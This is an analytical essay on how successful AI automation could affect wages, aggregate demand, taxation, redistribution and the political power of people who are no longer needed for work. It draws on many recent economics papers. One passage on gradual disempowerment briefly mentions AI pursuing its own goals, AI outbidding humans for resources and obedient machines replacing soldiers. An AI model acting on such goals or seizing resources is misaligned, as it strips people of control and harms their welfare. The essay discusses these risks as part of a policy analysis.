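In the example, a subsidy of about 2% of wages would keep everyone employed without a cut in the real interest rate. It would cost a little over 1% of output, and Fornaro and Wolf have the owners pay for it. A government could achieve much the same by cutting taxes on labour, which raise a large part of government revenue in most rich countries.

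Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to stop firms from automating. A 2% subsidy on a $15,000 monthly salary is $300, which would hardly matter to an employer comparing the manager with a $200 AI agent. The subsidy helps by keeping up spending, which creates work for people elsewhere. But if the economy is already at full employment, it can do harm, because the extra spending forces the central bank to raise interest rates and firms then invest less.

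Wage subsidies also move less income to workers as AI takes over more work. When wages make up 60% of national income, a 2% subsidy moves 1.2% of national income to workers. When wages make up 5%, it moves 0.1%, and people without jobs get nothing. A government would then have to pay people whether they worked or not.

### What owners do with their savings

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a more extreme case, an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they can buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts, but the owners want only 200.

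Imas then gives a numerical example for a larger economy. Workers spend 90% of their income and owners 20%, and together they spend another 38 regardless of income. With a labour share of 60%, the spending that depends on income equals 62% of output. The fixed 38 makes up the other 38%, so output is 38/0.38 = 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. Spending that depends on income falls to 23.5% of output, and cheaper goods raise fixed spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. That 40 makes up the other 76.5%, so output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

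In this version nobody invests the unspent money. When Imas adds investment but limits how far interest rates can fall, output drops even further, to about 37. Firms would have had to invest more than half of everything the economy produced to keep output at 100, compared with 15% before, and firms don't build factories when they expect few customers. Fornaro and Wolf's rule gives an output of 42 for the same fall in the labour share.

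Imas does not expect output to shrink in practice. He thinks the labour share will fall less, rich people will find new things to buy, such as life-extending treatments, and governments will step in first. In his example, the fixed part of spending would have to double to 76.5 to keep output at 100. He also points out that workers could be much worse off even if GDP kept growing.

New luxuries might help less than Imas hopes, because the owners in Fornaro and Wolf's model save because they like being wealthy, not because they run out of things to buy. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a figure of only about 1.6 cents of extra consumption for each dollar that AI profits add to the value of shares. That figure is an input for testing a model, not a measured effect. It also applies to wealth, and owners probably spend a larger part of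 their dividends.

But saving can also pay for investment. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, owners also save more as they grow richer, but interest rates can fall freely, so firms borrow everything owners save and spend it on more data centres, factories and offices. This spending keeps businesses from running short of customers. The economy can settle at a much higher level of output, with higher wages but a smaller share of income for workers. For example, if AI did as much work as all people combined, workers' share would halve.

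Wages end up higher in Caballero's model only because he assumes that AI eventually reaches a fixed limit, such as a shortage of data or computing power. While AI is taking over more work, the wage stays flat because AI labour and ordinary capital grow at the same pace. It starts rising again only after AI reaches the limit. If AI had no such limit, the economy would still avoid a slump, but workers would gain nothing from its further growth.

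Reaching this richer economy is also risky, because investors have to overvalue AI companies for long enough to pay for the machines. If share prices fall too soon, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it began. If they fall later, shareholders lose money but the machines and the higher wages remain.

Too little saving could also do lasting damage. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement, and those savings pay for the economy's buildings and equipment. When software lasts longer, companies eventually need less new code, so wages fall, the young save less and the stock of buildings and equipment shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while wages fall by 25%.

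Lower interest rates would not cure this decline, because the economy lacks capital rather than customers. The decline disappears if people save a much larger share of their income. Since an economy cannot save too much and too little at once, these two dangers shouldn't be added together. If AI's profits go mostly to people as wealthy as the owners Fornaro and Wolf describe, too much saving seems the more likely problem.

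### Which conditions policy controls

According to Citadel Securities, a lasting slump would need much faster AI adoption, almost complete replacement of labour, no fiscal response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a slump begins with a three-point fall in the labour share, and investment stays at its previous level.

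Four conditions are enough if they occur together:

- The labour share falls.
- Owners save most of what they gain.
- The real interest rate does not fall far enough for firms and owners to make up the lost spending.
- The government does not replace enough of the workers' lost income.

The central bank controls the interest rate until it reaches zero, and the government can support workers' incomes at any time through subsidies, tax cuts or benefits. Neither can easily control how much owners save or how fast AI improves. But a slump needs all four conditions, so either institution can prevent one by removing the condition it controls.

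The greater risk is that central banks act late. In Citrini's scenario, well-paid people who lose their jobs live on their savings for two or three quarters, so spending holds up at first and the official figures look healthy. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues add in *AI and the global economy* that AI changes supply and demand at the same time, which makes it harder for central banks to tell whether an economy is overheating or weak. The early inflation could also lead them to raise rates just as layoffs begin.

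Falling tax receipts need not make the slump worse. People who lose income also pay less tax, which helps them keep spending as long as the government borrows the difference. The slump would worsen if the government cut its own spending instead, as many American states would have to because their laws require balanced budgets. Defaults on mortgages and private credit could also turn a mild slump into a severe one, though even Citrini accepts that rate cuts and bond purchases would help with this.

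A slump that lasted two or three years before policy corrected it would be much like the recession that a failed deployment would bring. It would add to the harm done by success, but would not show that success was worse than failure. The slump would have to last many years to make success worse. That would require either a very large fall in the labour share with interest rates already at zero, or a government that could support workers' incomes but chose not to.

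## Calculating how much income would have to be shared

If AI makes the economy larger, its owners could pay workers enough to leave them as well off as they would be if AI had failed, and still come out richer. This is the main objection to the claim that success would leave society worse off. In two simple examples, sharing a fifth to a quarter of capital income would be enough. Workers would need a much larger share if AI replaced them without raising output much, and a country might be unable to collect the money if foreigners owned its AI.

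### The break-even share

Set today's output at 1 and suppose that workers receive 58% of it. If AI fails, output falls by 1.8%, as in the IMF's market correction, and workers keep their share, so they receive 0.58 × 0.982, or about 0.57. If AI succeeds, output is g times as large and the labour share falls to b. Workers then earn gb in wages and owners receive g(1 − b). Workers do as well as they would after a failure when a share t of the owners' income reaches them, where

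g[b + t(1 − b)] = 0.58 × 0.982

Suppose output doubles and the labour share falls to 10%. Workers earn 0.20 and need another 0.37. Owners receive 1.80, so t is about 21%. If output rises by only 20% and the labour share falls to 30%, workers earn 0.36 and need another 0.21. Owners receive 0.84, so t is 25%. The table gives t for other combinations of output growth and labour share.

| Output compared with today | Labour share falls to 30% | Labour share falls to 10% | Labour share falls to 0 |
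|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39% | 52% | 57% |
| 1.2 times | 25% | 42% | 47% |
| 1.5 times | 11% | 31% | 38% |
| 2 times | None needed | 21% | 28% |
| 5 times | None needed | 2% | 11% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what g and b would be. The starting share matters less than g and b do. With Citrini's figure of 56% instead of 58%, the two examples require 19% and 23%.

The share of capital income that workers would need depends heavily on how much AI raises output. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the IMF's scenarios, AI that took over half of all paid work at half the cost would raise output by about 14%. If the labour share also halved, to 29%, workers would need 30% of capital income to make up for their lost earnings. So a deployment that only just counts as successful could require more sharing than one that doubles output.

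If output fell below 0.57, even giving workers all capital income would not be enough. In Imas's example of an economy with too few customers, output drops to about 0.52. But workers would spend the money they received, so paying them would prevent much of that drop.

### What the formula leaves out

Output with AI should be compared with what the economy would have produced in the same year without it. Suppose output doubles over twenty years with AI, but would have grown by 2% a year without it. AI has then made the economy only about 35% larger. With a labour share of 10%, workers need 36% of capital income, not 21%.

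Owners already pay taxes that help fund pensions and health care, so some of t would need no new tax. But workers also pay taxes out of their wages, and a government that lost this revenue would have to replace it before it could pay anyone extra.

Household savings reduce the amount of income that would have to be shared. If the poorer 90% of households owned a tenth of all capital, about half of the 21% would reach them without any policy. Very little of it would go to the poorest half, who own hardly any stock.

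Owners also have to replace worn-out machines. If this took a third of their income in the first example, workers would need 31% of what was left.

Some people can also lose a lot even if the average person does not. In a US economy of $32 trillion, the first example requires a transfer of about $11.8 trillion a year, or $35,000 for each resident. If everyone received that amount, a couple with three children who used to earn $60,000 would be far richer, but a single engineer who used to earn $150,000 would lose most of her income. To leave nobody worse off, the government would have to pay her much more than it paid most other people.

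### Keeping workers level or sharing the gain

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) works out taxes that would leave every group of workers better off than before AI. In its model, engineers build AI, nurses and managers use it but remain necessary, and translators and routine coders compete with it. As AI improves, engineers' pay rises faster than GDP, nurses' pay rises in line with GDP, and translators' pay falls with the price of AI. Since output grows throughout, a tax on engineers can always pay for a subsidy that makes up the translators' losses.

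The tax rate needed to keep translators at their old standard of living first rises, then falls, because a small part of income is enough once income has grown much larger. If the aim is to give everyone an equal share of the growth, the rate has to keep rising because the gap in market wages keeps widening.

The break-even formula produces the same pattern for capital income. In this invented path, AI becomes more capable from one row to the next.

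| Output compared with today | Labour share | Share of capital income that matches failure | Share that keeps workers at 58% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 45% | 12% | 24% |
| 1.2 times | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| 2 times | 10% | 21% | 53% |
| 5 times | 5% | 7% | 56% |

Sharing enough income to leave society as well off as if AI had failed is therefore hardest in the middle of the transition, when AI has replaced many people but output has not yet grown much. Owners might find the payments a heavy burden in ten years, even if they could easily afford them in thirty.

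Jackson and Kanik's proof covers a milder situation than successful deployment. In their model, the work of nurses and managers never loses its value, and when AI suppliers compete, all income goes to workers of some kind. Jackson and Kanik also assume that people work the same amount however heavily the government taxes them, so redistribution doesn't reduce output.

### The taxes that would disappear

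Governments now depend on taxing the income that AI would replace. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government raised about half its revenue from individual income taxes and another 35% from payroll taxes. If three-quarters of the income tax fell on pay, and the rest on income such as dividends and business profits, taxes on pay supplied over 70% of federal revenue.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) calculates the most that a tax on pay could raise. As a share of output, the maximum is s/(1 + εs), where s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when they take home less. If ε is 0.5, people work about 5% less when their take-home pay falls by 10%. The maximum is then 45% of output when the labour share is 58%, 26% when it is 30%, and less than 10% when it is 10%. All American taxes together raise about 25% of GDP. At a labour share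 of 30%, a government that taxed only pay would have to take about 83% of it to raise that much.

Korinek and Lockwood would shift to taxing consumption. A consumption tax adds the same percentage to the price of what people buy, whether they pay with wages, dividends or an inheritance, so it still raises money when wages disappear. It also doesn't discourage investment, because people pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or save it and spend it later. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments, people who spend little receive more than they pay.

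They calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace all current US taxes. To leave workers no worse off in the first break-even example, the rate would have to be about 48%, assuming households consume two-thirds of output, workers save nothing and all the revenue goes to workers. Funding any other government spending would require a higher rate. Hungary has the highest standard rate of value-added tax in the European Union, at 27%.

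At such rates, more people would evade the tax or do things themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood accept that governments might then have to tax ordinary returns on capital as well, even though this discourages investment. They would rather tax rents first, which are returns above the level needed to make an investment worthwhile. Land and monopolies earn rents, which a government can in principle tax heavily without reducing output.

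Consumption taxes stop working if the owners of AI, or AI systems that control their own resources, reinvest nearly everything. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly, although taking more today leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is about 4% of the capital each year, but it rises to about 11% if AI capital grows quickly and people are less willing to wait for their share.

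### Which policies keep working

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) ask which policies would still reduce inequality as AI improves. They compare three stages: AI is only a tool, AI fully automates some essential tasks, and AI can do all of them. In the first two stages, labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run because the economy still needs people, but in the third its share falls to zero.

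They expect the income to go to the owners of hardware, rather than of AI software, when capable software is plentiful and hardware is scarce. Anyone who has a program can copy it almost for free, but running it takes chips, and physical work takes robots. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, might therefore reduce inequality at first, but its revenue would shrink as a share of the economy.

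Growiec and colleagues think two policies would work best. One is a basic income that the government funds by taxing capital and raises as capital income grows. The other is universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal claim on company profits. People could not sell these claims, since otherwise those short of money would sell and ownership would become concentrated again. Capital owners would have a reason to hide their profits from a tax or lobby against raising the basic income. Universal basic capital makes this harder because the public already owns part of the profits.

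A basic income might be affordable and still fall well short of break-even. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or 13% of today's output. In the first break-even example, that sum is only 7% of capital income, a third of what workers would need to be as well off as if AI had failed.

Growiec and colleagues and Korinek and Lockwood disagree about taxing capital partly because Growiec and colleagues compare how much each policy narrows inequality, but not how much it slows growth. Growth affects whether workers end up better off than if AI had failed, because a tax that reduces output increases the share of it they would need. This favours consumption taxes early on, when the gains are small. Some lost growth matters much less once output has multiplied several times.

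### When capital no longer needs workers

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. An extra hammer is worth little when nobody is free to use it, so returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated capital. If robots can use the hammers, accumulating capital no longer lowers returns or raises wages.

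Suppose two families start with the same wealth and earn 20% a year on it. The first reinvests 80% of its income and the second reinvests 50%. After thirty years the first is about five times as rich as the second, which has no wages to help it catch up. Very wealthy investors can also buy into private companies that ordinary savers cannot. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

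They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They suggest that the figure for income might be 0.95 after full automation, even before differences in saving widened the gap. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

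Workers would not necessarily be poorer than if AI had failed to replace human labour. Trammell and Patel allow that wages might be very high in absolute terms. A family with a tiny share of an enormous economy could live better than it does now, but many people would still consider such a society worse because its richest members would have so much power.

Trammell and Patel propose a global, progressive tax on capital, with heavier taxes on large inheritances. Taxing natural resources would not be enough, because they account for only about 5% of world income. The tax has to be global because capital moves easily. An investor with equal holdings in two countries might send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country would have twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, it would take a year.

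Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a labour share of zero is an extreme case. It requires either machines that replace people perfectly at everything, or returns that stay high enough for capital to grow forever. Rapid progress makes high returns harder to sustain because machines become obsolete sooner. If interest is 5%, a $100,000 machine that loses 10% of its value in a year has to earn $15,000, but one that loses 30% has to earn $35,000. Investors might therefore stop adding machines while workers still receive 30% or 40% of income. In the break-even table, workers who receive 30% of income need no transfer if the economy doubles.

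Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would lower workers' pay before full automation, while people and machines still work together, because reduced investment would leave fewer machines per worker. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but consider this justified if the aim is to limit inequality. In a note added later, they say a flat consumption tax with equal payments would avoid this inefficiency once capital does all the work, though ownership would still become concentrated. A consumption tax therefore seems better for protecting workers' incomes, but a capital tax seems better for keeping ownership widely spread.

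### A few sellers of AI or many

How much the government has to redistribute also depends on how much AI companies compete. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan compares a future in which a few platforms charge high prices with one in which many similar models compete.

In the earlier example of the insurer's $4 million call centre, suppose the chatbot costs $400,000 to run. A supplier without competitors could charge $3.9 million and keep $3.5 million as profit. The insurer's customers would then gain as little as they would from so-so automation, even though the technology is excellent. If competing suppliers pushed the price down to $400,000, competition between insurers would turn much of the saving into lower premiums.

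Rajan considers the competitive future more likely on current trends. White-collar workers could still lose their jobs, but cheaper goods would make their savings go further, and growing firms would hire people elsewhere. He thinks governments could encourage this outcome by regulating AI prices or refusing to protect AI developers from companies that copy their models.

Competition between AI developers would not necessarily spread the gains to everyone, though. If Growiec and colleagues are right about hardware, the owners of chips and data centres could still collect much of the income.

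Jackson and Kanik find that an AI monopoly's profits are at first too small for a tax on them to make up for displaced workers' losses, but later become large enough to cover the losses by themselves. The monopoly also raises the price of AI, which slows both displacement and the growth that could fund compensation.

Rajan also argues that it would be hard for tax officials to work out which profits came from AI, and for benefit offices to distinguish workers replaced by AI from those who lost their jobs in an ordinary downturn. Governments could avoid the second problem by paying generous benefits to all unemployed people. But as long as many jobs still need people, employers would then have to offer higher wages to attract workers and would create fewer jobs.

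Taxing or regulating the platforms could also cause some of the damage people associate with AI failing. Rajan asks how the companies would repay their debts if governments took much of their profits, and whether a financial crisis would follow.

### Countries that own little AI

India earned roughly $390 billion from exported services in the year to March 2025, about a tenth of its GDP, much of it from software and office work. Suppose an American bank pays an Indian firm $100 million a year for such work and then switches to an American AI that costs $30 million. The bank saves $70 million and the AI supplier receives $30 million. India loses the whole $100 million, and its government cannot tax either American company's gain.

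A poorer country can also use AI at home while the profits go abroad. In the second break-even example, workers need 25% of capital income. If foreigners own half the capital and the government cannot tax them, workers need 50% of what domestic owners receive. If foreigners own 80%, even taking everything from domestic owners would not be enough. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can make a country look more equal, because the richest owners live elsewhere, but the country has less income to share.

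India would gain in other ways, for example from cheaper software and medical advice. It could also tax AI services that people use in India, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend for services sold to consumers. But such a tax would not apply to the American bank.

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end poor countries' progress in catching up with rich ones. A poor country now grows quickly by importing machines and know-how that make its workers more productive. If machines no longer need workers, investors have little reason to choose a country for its labour. Oil and minerals may help some countries, but foreigners often own these resources, including about half of South Africa's. For a country that relies on income from its people's work, AI that succeeds at replacing labour could therefore be worse than AI that fails, even if world output doubled. Only money from abroad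 could make up the difference, and Trammell and Patel call hopes for redistribution between countries utopian.

### Owning shares instead of taxing profits

Alaska and Norway show how a government can share income from an industry that needs few workers. Both saved oil revenue in funds that invest around the world. Norway's is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per Norwegian, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it a year through its ordinary budget. Alaska's is worth a little over $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident. In 2025 the state paid each eligible resident $1,000 from the fund, but it spent most of what it withdrew on public services.

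A fund that owns shares in AI companies would pay out most when workers most needed the money. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to insurance, because the returns would be modest if AI disappoints and large if AI transforms the economy. Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil they already had a claim to, but AI companies belong to investors. A government would have to buy the shares, take them as a tax or persuade the companies to give them away.

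In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies hand over half their shares in a one-time transfer and give the public votes and seats on their boards. According to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026), the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and an initial 5% dividend would pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year.

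That is about $350 billion a year, or 3% of the $11.8 trillion that workers would need in the first break-even example. The shares would probably gain value if AI succeeded, but the dividend would have to grow almost 34-fold to reach that amount. It falls short because the bill covers only the largest AI companies, while the break-even calculation counts all capital income, including the profits of insurers and factories that use AI.

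Taking half a company's shares once, without warning, does not discourage investments already made. But it could discourage new ones if investors expected it to happen again, which is why Korinek and Lockwood consider surprise taxes on existing capital impractical. Congress had not passed the bill by August, when the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

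Other proposals rely on companies to volunteer. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, according to the American Action Forum. In July, UNN's *OpenAI предлагает передать администрации Трампа 5% акций* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares. President Trump has also discussed voluntary stakes with AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is about $175 per American, and a 5% dividend on it would pay each person about $9 a year.

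Even small stakes could influence policy because, as Axios points out, a government that owns part of an AI company gains financially when the company grows. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such a fund as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. The US government already owns shares in more than a dozen companies. Fortune (2026) points out that these holdings lack the special inspector general and oversight panel that Congress created for the 2008 bank rescue.

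## Judging whether people who are not needed for work would keep political power

The owners of AI might refuse to share its gains, even if they could easily afford to. Workers can press for a share today partly because employers and governments need their work, taxes and military service. If AI ended that need, people could still vote, but they would have fewer ways to punish a government that ignored them. History supports part of this worry. Elites have often given up power because they feared revolt, and oil money seems to help dictators stay in office. But oil has not turned established democracies such as Norway into dictatorships. The danger is greatest where democracy is already weak, or where AI replaces soldiers and police as well as other workers.

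### How being needed gives people power

The argument has four steps:

1. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. People can withhold their work or their obedience, which has helped them win votes, schools and welfare.
3. AI that does their jobs removes the need for their cooperation.
4. Owners and governments can then refuse to share, even if sharing would cost them little.

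In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters were on strike for almost five months and won limits on studios' use of AI. A studio that could get good scripts from AI would have had little reason to settle.

Being needed for work, though, gives people power only if they can collectively stop working without ruining themselves. Cotton planters needed enslaved workers, who had no political rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants make up nearly nine-tenths of residents and do most of the work, but they cannot vote, and those who strike risk deportation.

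### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their version of the argument on the resource curse, the tendency of some states funded by oil or minerals to neglect and repress their citizens. A government funded by income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and fair courts, while one funded by oil mainly needs to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by taxes from AI companies to behave like oil-funded ones.

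Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies supplied a share similar to oil's in those two countries, Drago and Laine would conclude that the intelligence curse had begun. The United States is far from that point, since most federal revenue still comes from taxes on pay.

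The same reasoning applies to jobs that AI cannot do well. Most parents would probably want a human teacher for their children. But if educated children no longer grow up to pay more tax, the government loses a reason to fund schools, and parents without wages cannot pay for them themselves.

Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil because oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and because their oil will eventually run out, which gives rulers some reason to train citizens for other industries. Governments might also hesitate to tax AI heavily enough to fund a basic income, because rival countries that taxed it less would pull ahead.

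### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument. People influence society deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also influence it without trying, because nothing works unless they take part. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more than people realise, since nobody has ever seen a society without it. They describe how AI could weaken it in three areas:

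- **The economy.** Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Without wages, more of the economy serves AI companies and their owners. Young people and employers also stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the change.
- **Culture.** An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them or lost to its rivals. AI could keep spreading such an ideology even if it harmed everyone who believed it.
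- **The state.** AI companies replace workers as the main source of tax, machines replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and AI drafts and interprets laws that citizens struggle to understand.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an unhealthy economy can influence the government that might otherwise correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public opinion. Even if the government succeeds in taxing AI and paying everyone an income, people will come to depend on the government instead of employers, while the government will stop depending on them.

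In the milder outcome they describe, people live well but have little say in decisions. In the worst, AI outbids people for land and energy, so they cannot meet their basic needs.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way, but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Davidson also finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI to warn them. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing its own goals are each ten times more likely than all humans losing power even though AI does what its makers want.

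Legal ownership does not always bring control, however. British customs officers still collect money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. But kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it, and Charles I was executed as a result. The people at the top would probably resist losing power too. In a successful deployment, where AI stays under its owners' control, the main danger is therefore that a few people gain power over everyone else.

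### Why elites extended the vote

The second step of the argument is historical. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why the rich men who controlled nineteenth-century parliaments gave votes to people who would then tax them. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales fell from a Gini coefficient of 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901.

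They argue that elites feared revolution and could not calm people with promises, because the elites would break them once the danger had passed. An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. The poor are 80% of the population and earn 40 each, while the rich earn 340 each, so average income is 100.

- If the rich share nothing, a poor person has 40 a year.
- If the poor get the vote, they tax everyone at 30% and divide the money equally, which gives each of them 58.
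- A revolution destroys 60% of the country's wealth and leaves each poor person 50.

Suppose the poor can revolt only in some years, perhaps because they are rarely well organised. The rich offer to pay the full 58 in those years only. If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, and revolt is possible in one year out of five, the offer is worth about 45 a year. The poor would rather have a revolution, so the rich must give them the vote to prevent one. If revolt is possible in three years out of five, the offer is worth about 51.5, and the rich can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party, built a welfare state instead of extending the vote.

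The model is a problem for the claim that people lose power when nobody needs their work. Suppose AI makes the work of the poor worthless while total income stays the same. With a 30% tax, democracy now gives each poor person only 30, but a revolution still gives them 50. The poor have more reason to revolt than before, which gives the rich more to fear. Losing their jobs weakens people only if it also makes revolt harder, for example because they can no longer organise at work.

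AI that guards the rich is a greater threat to people's power than AI that replaces clerks. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) adds repression to the model. In the original example, democracy costs each rich person 72 a year, or 720 in total if they value future years as before. The rich repress if that would cost each of them less than 720, and otherwise extend the vote. Repression is expensive when soldiers might change sides, so machines that never disobey could make it cheap.

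Aidt and Jensen also tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events abroad as a measure of how threatened each country's rulers felt. One more event in Europe was associated with a two-percentage-point rise in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major reform. That would raise a 5% chance of reform in a given year to about 8%. An unmeasured factor could explain the result, but it would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as everything they measured. They also found some evidence that wars led to wider voting rights, which fits the idea that states reward people they need as soldiers.

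Elites probably had reasons besides fear to extend the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage* that many rich people gained from reform. Politicians with few voters could win by handing out favours, but with many voters they had to offer things that everyone used, such as clean water and sewers. Owners of AI might likewise prefer a well-run democracy to a corrupt government that could seize their companies.

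### What oil has done to governments

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed research on oil states and found robust evidence that oil keeps authoritarian governments in power longer and increases some kinds of corruption. In his own first test, published in 2001, he compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Leonard Wantchekon estimated that a 1% rise in a country's dependence on raw material exports made authoritarian rule nearly 8% more likely.

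Comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy and Norway a democracy before either found oil, so oil cannot explain that difference. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself as its dependence on resources changed. They found no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2012). They accepted that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized control of it, and democracy became less likely to replace dictatorship.

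This finding matters for plans to give the public a stake in AI, because a government that owns half of the largest AI companies resembles an oil state more than it resembles one that taxes thousands of businesses and millions of workers. The stake would help pay for a basic income, but it would also give a bad government money that it could spend without anyone's approval. Paying the profits straight to citizens, as universal basic capital would, reduces this risk, though citizens would still need courts to protect their claims.

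### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil in 1969. It saved much of the money, and its citizens kept control of the government. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that Norway and Congo, two of the examples in *The Intelligence Curse*, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison because each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut deaths of young children from 159 per thousand births in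 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's ruler faced a rebellion that lasted until the mid-1970s, and he spent heavily on public services. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which rulers share when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could spot rebels early and defeat them with drones.

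*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". Both countries' governments give citizens generous benefits but little say over who rules them. An AI economy run this way might leave most people richer than if AI had failed to replace human labour, but unable to object if the benefits stopped.

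### Votes without jobs

The simplest objection is that nobody needs a job to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to elect representatives, regulate AI and direct money to the workers it replaces. If most adults were out of work, they would be a majority of voters.

Pensioners show that people can have political power without working. Social Security, the US public pension, accounts for more than a fifth of federal spending, and politicians rarely dare to cut it. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25.

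But pensioners live among people who do work. If a president cancelled elections, workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to help, which would protect pensioners' votes as well. Something like this happened in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Many of the soldiers he sent to parliament were reluctant to use force, lawmakers got in and voted against martial law within hours, and a large union federation called a general strike. If obedient machines had replaced the soldiers and strikers, lawmakers would have had to rely much more on the president's respect for the law.

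Institutions are also hard to remove once they exist. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites cannot take the vote back, because people are harder to exclude once they have formed parties, though they acknowledge that coups happen. Because of this assumption, their model explains how people win the vote better than it predicts whether they would keep it after AI had replaced them. Norway doesn't settle the question either, since it gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still depends on human workers, officials and soldiers.

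### Whether owners would share because it is cheap

Rich owners might share without anyone forcing them. If output grew fivefold and wages disappeared, giving workers 11% of capital income would leave them as well off as if AI had failed to replace them. Owners might pay that in return for a peaceful society.

Present-day giving suggests a smaller sum. Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity, and much of this goes to churches, universities and hospitals. If AI failed, workers would receive about 57% of today's output. If AI succeeded, workers earned nothing, and owners gave them 2% of output, output would have to grow more than 28-fold before workers were as well off as if AI had failed. Even at the 18% yearly growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, that would take about twenty years.

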